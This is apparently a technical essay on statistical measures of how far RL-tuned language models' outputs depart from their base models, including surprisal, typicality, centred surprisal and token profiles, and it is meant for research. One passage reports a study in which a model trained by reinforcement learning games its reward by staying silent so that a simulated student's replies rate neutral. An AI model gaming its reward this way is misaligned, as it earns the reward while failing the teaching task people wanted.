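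The base model's perplexity does tend to rise with the difficulty of the problem. For R1's reasoning on OlympiadBench, the base model's perplexity was 1.17 on problems that only the base model solved, 1.41 on those that only ProRL solved, and 1.62 on those that neither solved. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that problems with more predictable solutions gained more from training. Perplexity therefore gives a rough ranking of problems, but no value marks the point beyond which the base model can't find a solution.

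### Which tokens count

An average also depends on where the scored text starts and stops. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B during RLVR that rewarded incorrect answers, which still improves the model's accuracy on some benchmarks. Over 150 training steps, the perplexity of the answer fell on the MATH-500 benchmark, while the perplexity of the full text rose.

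Yan and colleagues think this happened because the model had probably seen the benchmark's problems during pretraining. Training made it better at recalling the answers and worse at predicting the text of the questions. In two models from the Llama and OLMo families, which showed no signs of such memorisation, perplexity rose on both measures.

The probability of a short answer can change greatly with little effect on the perplexity of the full text. Suppose a question has 200 tokens and its answer has 5. During training, the average surprisal of the question rises from 0.5 to 0.6 nats per token, and that of the answer falls from 2.0 to 0.5. The perplexity of the full text then rises from 1.71 to 1.82, even though the probability of the exact answer, given the question, rises from 0.005% to 8%.

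The context before the scored tokens matters just as much. The answer "12" may be nearly certain after a page of working that ends in "6 + 6 =", and very unlikely straight after the question. If the base model scores the answer after the tuned model's working, a low perplexity shows only that the base model can get the answer from that working, not that it would have produced the working itself.

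Yan and colleagues scored the text with the model at each stage, so their curves show how training changed the model. Only the score from before training shows whether an answer was already likely under the base model. A falling curve shows that the answer became more likely, but the fall could have started from a probability of one in ten or one in a billion.

### Changes in style

Average perplexity is much better at detecting small changes across many tokens than changes confined to a few. If a tuned model adopts a new tone or layout that adds 0.05 nats to every token, a 2,000-token response gains 100 nats, and its perplexity rises by 5%. The 20 correct decisions, which turned almost certain failure into success, added 14 nats and raised perplexity by only 0.7%. Yue and colleagues' result therefore shows only that, on the two problems they tested, RLVR had not led the model to write text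 that was improbable under its base model throughout.

Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, use perplexity to measure style. They first trained a Qwen3 model to judge whether solutions were correct, and then to write its own solutions. At each step of the judging stage, they sampled ten outputs and computed their perplexity under the supervised fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning had started. The average perplexity rose noticeably during this stage but stayed almost flat during ordinary RLVR.

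The rise suggests that the model was writing differently, but the reason is less clear. At the judging stage, the model comments on a finished solution. If the ten outputs were such comments, part of the rise came from the change of task and not from a lasting change in style. A simple word count supports a lasting change. When the model went on to write solutions, it used words such as "but", "however" and "wait" less often as training continued.

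A model can get better at solving problems while its text remains, on average, just as predictable to the model it started from. With ordinary RLVR, the likelihood curve stayed flat while average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 74.0% to 76.1% and accuracy on the competition set HMMT rose from 57.1% to 60.8%.

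## Correcting for length and redundancy

Padding a response with predictable text lowers its average surprisal per token. Using the total surprisal avoids this problem, because no token has negative surprisal and so padding can't lower the total. But the total tends to grow with length, so a longer response can score higher even if its tokens are no more surprising on average.

### Total surprisal

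Suppose a base model's ordinary text averages 0.4 nats per token. A 1,000-token sample then has a total surprisal of about 400 nats, or a probability near 10⁻¹⁷⁴. A 200-token sample of very odd text at 2 nats per token has the same total. A cut-off on total surprisal low enough to exclude the odd text would also exclude almost everything the base model writes at 1,000 tokens or more.

The same arithmetic causes problems in training. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that made a known reference answer more likely. When the reward was the answer's probability, training on long answers made no progress because the probabilities were practically zero. Using the logarithm of the probability worked for both short and long answers. Because the logarithm is a sum over tokens, long answers produce rewards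 that are larger in magnitude, so they also tested a version that divides by the answer's length.

Total surprisal would still be a usable measure if tuning did not change response length. Wu and colleagues measured average response length and token entropy on five mathematics benchmarks and found that tuning raised both in some models and lowered both in others. The last column below is the product of the two, which approximates the total surprisal of each model's own responses under that same model.

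| Base model → tuned model | Length (tokens) | Entropy per token (nats) | Product (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B → ProRL-1.5B | 10,422 → 6,479 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 4,600 → 3,400 |
| DeepSeek-7B → AceReason-7B | 7,745 → 6,995 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 2,900 → 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 7,745 → 10,096 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 2,900 → 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-14B → AceReason-14B | 6,755 → 8,697 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 2,200 → 1,200 |
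| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 1,426 → 4,989 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 260 → 1,400 |

AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B started from the same base model, but AceReason's responses are shorter than the base model's, while Skywork's are 30% longer. Length also doesn't track predictability. Skywork's tokens are so much more predictable that the product of response length and average unpredictability per token is more than 40% lower than the base model's.

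These entropies describe each model on its own text, so they don't give the base model's surprisal for the tuned model's text. But the lengths alone are enough to distort a comparison of total surprisal. If DAPO's text had the same average surprisal under Qwen2.5-32B as Qwen's own text, 0.18 nats per token, DAPO's average response would total 898 nats, against 257 for the base model's, and would look about 10²⁷⁸ times less probable. For ProRL, the error is in the opposite direction. At 0.44 nats per token, its shorter responses would look about 1,700 nats more probable than the base model's own.

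The simplest remedy is to compare like with like. For a tuned output of n tokens, one collects base-model responses to the same prompt that are also about n tokens long, and computes

(S − mₙ) / dₙ,

where S is the output's total surprisal under the base model, and mₙ and dₙ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals for the matched responses.

Matching responses by length runs short of data where tuning has changed the length most. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 1,247 tokens per response and DAPO averaged 6,908. The few base-model responses that run to 7,000 tokens may well be unusual, such as responses stuck in a loop. Matching also removes any novelty in the length itself. If only one base-model response in 10,000 gets that long, a tuned response of that length is already rare under the base model, whatever tokens it contains. One can account for this by adding back 9.2 nats, the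 natural logarithm of 10,000.

Cutting all responses to their first 1,000 tokens avoids the shortage, but in a long solution it usually throws away the answer.

### Why the likeliest output almost never appears

Even among outputs of equal length, a lower total doesn't mean that the base model is more likely to write something of that kind, as greedy text showed. The alternatives can be counted exactly for a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time and is flipped 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about one in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, so one of them comes up in 13% of trials.

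If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, about 94% of 100-flip trials give between 5 and 15 tails. These sequences have total surprisals between 21.5 and 43.5 nats, and the entropy of 100 flips is 32.5 nats. A run of 100 heads has a surprisal of only 10.5 nats, so it falls below the usual range.

Information theorists call the usual range the typical set. For N draws with an entropy of H per draw, it contains every sequence y that satisfies

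| −(1/N) ln p(y) − H | ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. For large enough N, the probability of landing in this set is above 1 − ε, even though the set leaves out the likeliest sequence of all.

Researchers who hoped to recognise unfamiliar images by their low likelihood ran into this problem with image generators. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the image generator Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, then scored photographs of house numbers from SVHN. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per colour value and the house numbers only 2.389. (A bit is 0.69 nats.) Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image, which means Glow gave them a higher likelihood than new pictures of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generator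 also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood.

Those models are now outdated, but the explanation published a year later applies to any model that assigns probabilities. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number. They conjectured that the house numbers, like the run of 100 heads, were individually very probable but outside the typical set.

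Their test averages the total surprisals of a batch of inputs and subtracts the model's entropy. If the result is too far from zero in either direction, the batch fails. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out data and measuring how far their results fall from zero. The test detected the out-of-distribution images in several of the difficult cases, but its result on the same pair of image sets could depend heavily on the type of generative model.

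The same test works for a tuned model's responses to a prompt, with the average total surprisal of the base model's own responses as the entropy. But Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the test can fail to reject a different source if that source's typical set lies inside the model's own. This matters a great deal here because a tuned model that always gets right what its base model gets right by luck can be such a source. High-entropy models have larger typical sets, which can contain the typical sets of more sources.

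### Centred surprisal

Unlike coin flips, tokens don't all have the same entropy. After "6 + 6 =" the next token is nearly certain, while at the start of a sentence hundreds of words may be possible. Responses also differ in length. A single entropy for the whole response ignores these differences, so it makes more sense to compare each token's surprisal with the base model's entropy at that position.

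Let sₜ be the surprisal of the token at position t, and let hₜ be the base model's entropy there, given the prompt and all the earlier tokens. Centred surprisal is the sum of the differences over an output of n tokens:

C = (s₁ − h₁) + (s₂ − h₂) + … + (sₙ − hₙ).

When a response is sampled from the base model, each difference averages zero regardless of the preceding text. The sum therefore also averages zero, so longer responses have no built-in advantage or disadvantage.

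The sum still wanders around zero by chance, and the size of that wandering is easy to work out. Let vₜ be the variance of the surprisal at position t, meaning the average of (surprisal − hₜ)² over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Because each difference averages zero regardless of the past, differences at separate positions are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The number of standard deviations from zero is therefore

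z = C / √(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ).

Centring separates the two cases of the token "12" that surprisal alone could not. Where the model strongly favoured "14", the centred surprisal of "12" is 2.60 nats. Where twenty numbers were equally likely, it is zero, because picking any one of them is ordinary.

Suppose a tuned model writes a 2,000-token response. Along this text, the base model's entropy averages 0.45 nats per token, the text's surprisal averages 0.30, and the standard deviation is 0.9 nats per token. Then C is 2,000 × (0.30 − 0.45), or −300 nats. The standard deviation of the sum is 0.9 × √2,000, or about 40 nats, so the response's total surprisal is about 7.5 standard deviations below the value expected from the base model along that path.

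The text's perplexity under the base model is 1.35, compared with the 1.57 expected from the entropy. Its typicality indicates that the base model would almost never write it when sampling from its unmodified probabilities, although by the reasoning of the perplexity studies, the low perplexity would be evidence that the model could easily have written it. A few outlier tokens can't cause such a shortfall, because a token with zero surprisal lowers the sum only by the entropy at that position. The shortfall requires a steady preference for likely tokens over hundreds of positions, which is what sharpening produces.

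Unmodified probabilities are an important condition, though. In the four-word example "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.21 nats, but sampling at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 gives an average surprisal of 1.02. The base model's own samples would then have a centred surprisal of about −0.20 nats per token and would fail the test after enough tokens. To fix this, one can replace hₜ with the average surprisal of the tokens that the sampler would choose:

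kₜ = Σ r(v) × (−ln q(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v, q is the base model's probability and r is the probability after temperature and truncation. In the example kₜ is 1.02. The variance needs the same change. If a tuned model's text is still far below zero after this, the sampler alone can't explain the concentration.

A test for unusually high centred surprisal misses a lot. In the example of the 20 decisions, the base model chooses between two equally likely options each time, so every right choice has a centred surprisal of exactly zero. Even if the base model gave each right choice only a 10% chance, the 20 choices would add about 40 nats to the total, which is only one standard deviation for a 2,000-token response.

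### Copied and repeated text

Centring deals with length, but redundant text can still lower the average nats per token enough to hide less predictable passages. Suppose a response has 100 tokens of new reasoning at 2 nats each and 900 tokens copied from the question or from earlier lines at 0.02 nats each. The total is 218 nats and the average is 0.22 nats per token, for a perplexity of 1.24. The response as a whole therefore looks more predictable than a base model's ordinary text at 0.4 nats per token, even though the new reasoning alone has a perplexity of 7.4.

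The copied part still affects centred surprisal, even though both surprisal and entropy are close to zero there. A surprisal of 0.02 nats corresponds to a probability of 98%, so the base model would make about 18 errors in 900 tokens of copying, and a flawless copy has fewer errors than expected. If the remaining 2% always goes to a single alternative, the entropy is about 0.10 nats and the copied part has a centred surprisal of −70 nats. If the entropy in the new part averages 1.3 nats, its 100 tokens contribute +70. The two parts cancel and the response scores zero, although the base model would not normally write either part.

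The direct remedy is to mask the copied spans. A program masks every run of, say, eight or more tokens that already appeared in the prompt or earlier in the response, and the sum or average covers only the unmasked tokens. In the example, this recovers the 2 nats per token of the new reasoning. The masked tokens should stay in the context when the base model scores the rest, or the later tokens will look more surprising than they are.

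Masking copied text misses a response that restates the question in different words. It can also remove important tokens, since the key step in a proof may be to repeat an equation from two pages earlier. The first few tokens of that equation reflect the decision to use it, and the rest are then almost fully predictable. A sensible rule would mask only the later tokens of each copied span.

Each time a model repeats a phrase, it can also become more likely to repeat it again. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found this effect in GPT-2 for the great majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. When they always took the most likely next token, 74% of the passages ended in a phrase that repeated at least three times, compared with 0.3% of human-written passages.

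Those results show that highly probable text can be far from typical. Under GPT-2, the greedy passages had a perplexity of 1.50, human writing had 12.38, and GPT-2's own unmodified samples had 22.73, or about 0.4, 2.5 and 3.1 nats per token. The greedy passages were by far the most probable and the least like the model's unmodified samples. But human writing was also more predictable than those samples, which Holtzman and colleagues describe as incoherent. Text can therefore be typical of a model's unmodified samples without being good, and a tuned version of a weak model may have to leave the base model's typical set to write well.

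Work since GPT-2 has examined why loops form. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that a single earlier occurrence of a sentence raises the probability of repeating it in over 90% of cases. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace loops to repetition in the training data, and they greatly reduced looping by reducing models' attention to repeated words during training. The effect persists in recent work. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies models shrunk by removing weights, describes a test in which the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" was pasted in repeatedly, and the probabilities of its tokens quickly levelled off close to certainty.

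When a tuned model's output gets stuck in a loop, thousands of tokens can add almost nothing to either total or centred surprisal, because the base model would also keep repeating once the loop was well under way. We need to check how likely the base model was to start repeating, and the first one or two repetitions contain nearly all the evidence on that.

### Subtracting complexity

Masking requires a rule for what counts as redundant. After the failures with house numbers, several groups looked for corrections that don't need such a rule. They tested these corrections on image generators that are long out of date, but the formulas apply to any model with computable probabilities.

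Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, noticed that simple images always came out as likely. When they took random noise and blurred it into larger and larger blocks of one colour, the likelihood rose at every step. Across all their image sets, likelihood followed the size of the compressed image file so closely that one could almost stand in for the other. They therefore subtracted the compressed size:

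score = surprisal − compressed length,

with both in bits. A high score means that a general-purpose compressor predicts the image well in comparison with the trained model, so the image probably comes from somewhere else.

They judged the correction by AUROC, the chance that a random foreign image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. For house numbers under Glow, AUROC rose from 0.083 with surprisal alone to 0.950 with the correction. With another generator, PixelCNN++, the correction lowered AUROC for foreign photographs from TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589. House numbers are much simpler than CIFAR-10 pictures, but TinyImageNet photographs are about as complex, so there was little difference in complexity to correct for. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) later extended the correction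 to diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator.

The subtraction goes wrong on text for a different reason. General-purpose compressors have no model of English or mathematics. If one needs 3 bits per character and a token has four characters, it uses 12 bits, or 8.3 nats, for a token that a language model encodes in 0.4 nats. An ordinary 1,000-token response then scores 400 − 8,300, or −7,900 nats. The response with 900 copied tokens compresses to little more than the size of its 100 new ones, so it scores about 218 − 830, or roughly −600 nats. This higher score makes it look much further outside the base model's distribution, almost entirely because it's repetitive.

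Dividing works better in this case. The ordinary response has 0.05 nats of surprisal per nat of compressed length and the copying one has 0.26, about five times as much. This matches the ratio between their 0.4 and 2 nats per token of new text. But compression removes only literal repetition, so a reworded question still counts as new text.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a second trained model instead of a compressor. They assumed that every input mixes background, such as the black area around a picture of a shoe, with meaningful content. To get a model of the background alone, they trained a copy of the main model on damaged data, in which they had replaced typically 10% to 20% of the values at random. The score is

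ln p(y) − ln b(y),

where p is the main model and b the background model. If both predict the background equally well, it cancels out and only the content is left.

The correction raised AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 on images of clothing against images of handwritten digits. On short stretches of bacterial DNA, where the task was to spot bacteria that the training data didn't contain, it raised AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. The plain likelihood of these stretches depended heavily on how many of their letters were G or C. DNA is a sequence of discrete symbols, like text, and its background and content are much harder to separate than a shoe and a black surround. The DNA result is therefore probably the better guide to what to expect with language.

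For a base language model, the choice of background model decides the answer. A small, weak model can predict grammar, layout and copied text, so subtracting its log-probability would leave mostly the reasoning. But a small model also predicts some of the easy reasoning, and it does worse than the base model on rare words that have nothing to do with reasoning. A stronger background model would cancel more of the style along with more of the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure. (Putting the tuned model in place of b gives a different measure, the likelihood ratio between the two models.)

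### Cross-perplexity

The correction closest to centred surprisal comes from attempts to detect machine-written text. Detectors long relied on machine text having low perplexity. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes how this fails when the detector doesn't have the prompt. If someone asks for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" will be surprising in the response no matter who writes it.

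Their method, Binoculars, divides the text's average surprisal by the average that a similar language model would be expected to have at the same positions:

B = average of sₜ / average of xₜ, with xₜ = Σ m₁(v) × (−ln m₂(v)).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the next-token probabilities of two closely related models, and the average of xₜ is the logarithm of what Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity. A GPT-4 passage about the capybara had an unusually high perplexity, but its B of 0.73 was well below their cut-off of 0.901, so it was classified as machine text. With a different cut-off, chosen to misclassify only one human text in 10,000, they detected over 90% of ChatGPT's output. *DACTYL* (2025), a later study of AI-text detection, uses Binoculars as its example of a detector that needs no training data.

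If both models are the base model, xₜ is the entropy hₜ, and B is the ratio form of centred surprisal. The tuned response with an average surprisal of 0.30 and an entropy of 0.45 then has a B of 0.67. If m₁ is instead the base model after temperature and truncation, xₜ is the adjusted average kₜ from above.

But the ratio does not account for length. With the same averages, a response of 20 tokens lies less than one standard deviation below normal and a response of 2,000 tokens lies 7.5 below, yet both have a B of 0.67. The ratio is also unreliable when the text is almost certain. If the base model has memorized a 200-token passage and gives 99.9% to each correct token and the rest to one alternative, it will recite the passage exactly 82% of the time. Each of those recitations is normal for the model but gets a B of 0.13. Hans and colleagues saw a similar effect with famous texts. The US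 Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of the 11 texts they tried were classified as machine-generated. The z-score handles the recitation much better, placing it only about half a standard deviation below zero.

### What a perfect model would still leave open

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem these corrections address would remain even with a perfectly trained model, at least for data that vary continuously. Such data have a probability density, which measures how tightly probability is packed around each point. Stretching the scale of measurement spreads the points out and lowers the density, and squeezing it does the opposite. Le Lan and Dinh show that one can choose a reversible change of scale that gives every point almost any density. Typicality has the same problem because it relies on the same densities. With two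 or more dimensions, one can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one without changing the overall distribution.

They illustrate the problem with an image of dark pixels in which about one in a thousand is white. A person would pick out the white pixels as outliers. But the dark pixels are spread over many shades and the white ones hardly vary, so white has as high a density as each dark shade. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test flags the white pixels.

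Le Lan and Dinh say that their proof doesn't carry over directly to language models. Token sequences have actual probabilities, which wouldn't change if every sequence were renamed. Total surprisal wouldn't change either, but averages and centred sums depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. A passage with 400 nats of surprisal averages 0.40 nats per token if it has 1,000 tokens and 0.32 if another tokenizer splits it into 1,250.

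Centred surprisal can also change with the tokenizer, even if the probabilities of the words stay the same. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.5 and two others have 0.25 each. If each word is a single token, the entropy is 1.04 nats and each rarer word has a surprisal of 1.39, so its centred surprisal is +0.35. If the tokenizer splits both rarer words into a shared first half and different second halves, producing either one takes two successive choices between equally likely tokens. Each choice has a centred surprisal of zero, so the word's total is also zero. Comparisons should therefore use one tokenizer, which is easy when the base and tuned models share one.

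A ratio of two densities stays the same under any reversible change of scale, because the change affects both densities in the same way. This favours Ren and colleagues' approach over plain likelihood. But as Le Lan and Dinh stress, someone has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing in advance what the abnormal cases look like.

### One odd step, then predictable text

The white pixels have a counterpart in language, a kind of response that the base model rarely starts but finishes almost automatically. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) produced one by reinforcement learning. The trained model wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, and the base model, Mixtral, wrote the student's. The trained model got a higher reward when the student's replies were automatically rated as more positive.

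Cohen and colleagues limited the trained model's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of up to 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing at all. This led the student to say nothing too, which was rated neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. The first few empty replies used nearly all of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the total. With the 10-nat limit, the teacher managed this only some of the time.

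Another language model that compared the conversations preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to that of the teacher with a 20-nat divergence budget 89% of the time, even though 20 nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the budget, which lowers the divergence per token further, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. They advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

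The total divergence also limits how rare a behaviour can be in the base model. If a tuned model always shows some behaviour and its total divergence is D nats, the base model must show that behaviour with a probability of at least e⁻ᴰ. For 20 nats this is about one in 485 million, and for 10 nats about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations behind Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept silent like this. They suggest that a model trained to predict text must assign some probability to simple patterns, however rarely people produce them, and that reinforcement learning then finds the ones that earn high reward.

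Length matching and centring don't reveal such a step in a long response. Suppose one token has 20 nats more surprisal than the entropy at its position, and the other 1,999 are ordinary. The centred surprisal of the response is then about 20 nats, while the standard deviation from chance over 2,000 tokens is 40 nats. Masking doesn't change the sum if the predictable text isn't a literal copy of anything, and dividing by the number of tokens reduces the 20 nats to 0.01. At the token itself, the standard deviation is 0.9 nats, so an excess of 20 nats is 22 standard deviations.

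## Surprisal profiles: where an output departs from the base model

The surprisal profile of an output lists the surprisal of each token in order, which makes a single improbable token easy to spot. A researcher obtains the profile by feeding the prompt and the tuned model's finished output into the base model and recording the probability of each token given the ones before it.

### Summaries of a profile

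A profile can have thousands of entries, so studies usually summarize it with a few numbers. The maximum is the surprisal of the least expected token. The 99th percentile is the surprisal that only 1% of the tokens exceed, so a single outlier hardly changes it. Studies may also report the share of tokens whose base probability falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a surprisal of 4.6 nats.

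Two outputs of 1,000 tokens can have the same total surprisal, 300 nats, and very different profiles:

| | Even profile | Spiky profile |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisals | 1,000 tokens at 0.3 nats | 980 tokens at 0.1 nats, 20 at 10.1 nats |
| Perplexity | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Maximum | 0.3 nats | 10.1 nats |
| 99th percentile | 0.3 nats | 10.1 nats |
| Share below probability 0.01 | 0% | 2% |

Many studies instead use the token's rank, which is its position when the base model's candidates are sorted from most to least probable. A token of rank 4 has a probability of at most one quarter, because three others are at least as likely, but its probability can be far lower. A token can therefore be among the base model's top five and still almost never be sampled. For example, if the base model gives 0.999 to one token and 0.0005 to the next, the second-ranked token has a surprisal of 7.6 nats.

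### Early work on chat models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used token ranks to compare chat models with their base models. One pair was Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences. They generated the chat model's answers to 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token, then found each token's rank in the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if its token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

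On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of apologies and refusals. In one example, the key answer, "Chihuahua", and most of the facts about the breed were unshifted.

Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of tuning mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from the base model. They also tested base models with a system prompt and three sample answers, and some did as well as their tuned versions, or better, on the paper's own evaluation. This is stronger evidence than the ranks because the base models had to write the answers themselves.

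### How few positions RLVR changes

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a much more detailed comparison for reasoning models. It studied two tuned versions of its main base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The first, SimpleRL, was trained with a penalty for departing from the base model. The second was trained with DAPO, which has no such penalty and lets a single update raise a token's probability by more than usual.

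They sampled 32 responses per problem from the tuned models on AIME24 and on the following year's competition, AIME25. At every position they compared the two models' next-token distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(q ‖ m) + ½ KL(π ‖ m),

where m is the average of the two distributions. It is 0 if the models agree completely and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no token in common. If the base model gives "so" 0.8 and "but" 0.2 and the tuned model reverses these numbers, the divergence is 0.19. Meng and colleagues counted anything above 0.1 as high.

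The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. These figures depend on the sampler, because Meng and colleagues applied top-p truncation at 0.7 before comparing the distributions. After truncation, the divergence is exactly zero at any position where both models give the same token a probability above 0.7. The reversal of "so" and "but" has the maximum divergence, because each model keeps only its own most likely token. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, and the changes were still sparse. The same was true for several other models and for a set of graduate-level science questions.

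Divergence was highest at the start of responses and rose a little again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. SimpleRL's changes were mostly at positions where the base model was already uncertain, while DAPO also changed some choices the base model had been confident about.

Meng and colleagues also trained the same base model on 42,000 examples of reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and this supervised fine-tuning produced larger divergences at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found larger divergences and more rank changes after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. In its reinforcement-learning model, the affected tokens were mostly logical words such as "But" and "So". Some difference is expected because RLVR trains a model on its own text, while these supervised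 runs used text from elsewhere.

### What happens at the positions that change

At high-divergence positions, about 30% of the tuned model's top tokens were already the base model's top token, and training had changed only their probability. The tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of these positions for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. About 5% of the DAPO model's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01, compared with almost none of the SimpleRL model's.

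Meng and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly reorders candidates that were already plausible under the base model. They add that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter, since the stronger of their two models had more of them. Those models differ in several ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. A more controlled comparison used two DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that differed in how far one update could raise a token's probability. The run with the looser limit promoted more tokens that had been very unlikely under the base model.

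In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had base models answer MATH-500 problems, always taking the most likely token, and recorded which token the tuned model ranked highest at each position in those answers. Across four pairs of models, the tuned model's top token was one the base model ranked second to fifth at 1% to 4% of positions. It was outside the base model's top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, or at most about one token in an 800-token response, although the researchers write in their summary that this never happens. The base model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times higher where it ranked the tuned model's top token second to fifth than where the two models agreed.

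These patterns depend on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon et al., 2026) changes RLVR to reward unexpected successes. The model rescores each of its correct attempts with a known solution in the prompt, and training gives extra weight to tokens that were more likely without the solution than with it.

The test used 30 training problems that the starting model had solved at most twice in eight attempts. At high-divergence positions, ordinary RLVR kept about 80% of the base model's top candidates, while the new method kept about half of the top 20. The new method also ranked tokens with a base probability below 0.001 first more than ten times as often as ordinary RLVR. With Qwen3-8B-Base on AIME24, it reached 27.9% accuracy, compared with 19.8% for ordinary RLVR, and solved 63.3% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 40.0%.

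Kim and colleagues call this genuinely new behaviour. That is a fair description of single tokens, but many of the words their method favours, such as "wait", "another" and "consider", can change how a solution reads without changing its strategy. The result does show that RLVR's changes don't have to be small and conservative.

### Which model favours each token

Divergence and entropy describe a position, not the token that the model actually wrote there. In the example above, the divergence is 0.19 whether the text continues with "so" or "but". Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, therefore used the signed difference in log-probability for the token in the text:

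Δ = ln π(token) − ln q(token).

For "but" this is +1.39, because the tuned model favours it, and for "so" it is −1.39.

*Sparse but Critical*, an earlier paper by much of the same team, compared three tuned models with their base models: a DAPO-trained model, Open-Reasoner-Zero and UniReason. Each model wrote 32 responses to every AIME24 problem. Histograms of entropy and KL divergence looked nearly identical for the base and tuned models' texts, but histograms of Δ differed. Most Δ values were near zero in both, with a long tail of positive values in the tuned models' texts and of negative values in the base models' texts.

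The opposite signs follow partly from the definition of Δ. Its average over the tuned model's choices at a position is the KL divergence from the tuned model to the base model, which cannot be negative, while its average over the base model's choices cannot be positive. The shape is more informative than the signs because it shows that a few tokens account for most of the difference.

Huang and colleagues also found that the tokens with the largest positive Δ tended to be unlikely even after training. To test whether unlikely tokens mattered, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a top-p filter on its practice attempts. Even a mild filter at 0.95 reduced accuracy substantially, and stricter filters reduced it further. The filter removes only the least likely tokens, so this is good evidence that training depends on them. However, the filter may also lower accuracy because the filtered attempts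 no longer follow the probabilities that training adjusts.

### How profiles mislead

Steps that are each plausible can add up to a response the base model would almost never write. Suppose a response involves fifty choices, each with a base probability of 0.2. Each choice has a surprisal of about 1.6 nats and could be the base model's second choice. Their total surprisal is about 80 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻³⁵.

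How unusual this is depends on the alternatives, as in the earlier example of the token "12". With five equally likely options each time, the response is ordinary. If a single alternative always had the remaining 0.8 probability, the base model would take the less likely option about ten times in fifty, and practically never all fifty times. Centred surprisal differs between these cases, but the maximum, the quantiles and the share of unlikely tokens are the same in both.

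Ranks have the same problem. In a 200-token answer with Lin and colleagues' average proportions, about 29 tokens rank second or third and 16 rank fourth or worse. Even if each has the highest probability its rank allows, these 45 tokens add at least 42 nats of surprisal. The base model would write that exact answer less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts, although 92% of its tokens are among the base model's three most likely at their positions.

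A few very unlikely tokens don't necessarily show that an output departs from the base model, because the base model's own long samples contain them too. Suppose 8% of the positions in a 5,000-token DAPO response, or 400, have high divergence, and the tuned model always writes its top token there. At Meng and colleagues' rate of 5%, about 20 of those tokens have a base probability below 0.01. If such tokens make up 1% of what the base model samples without truncation, its own responses of that length contain about 50. With top-p at 0.7 they would contain hardly any, so the base model's comparison samples have to use the same sampler as the tuned model's response.

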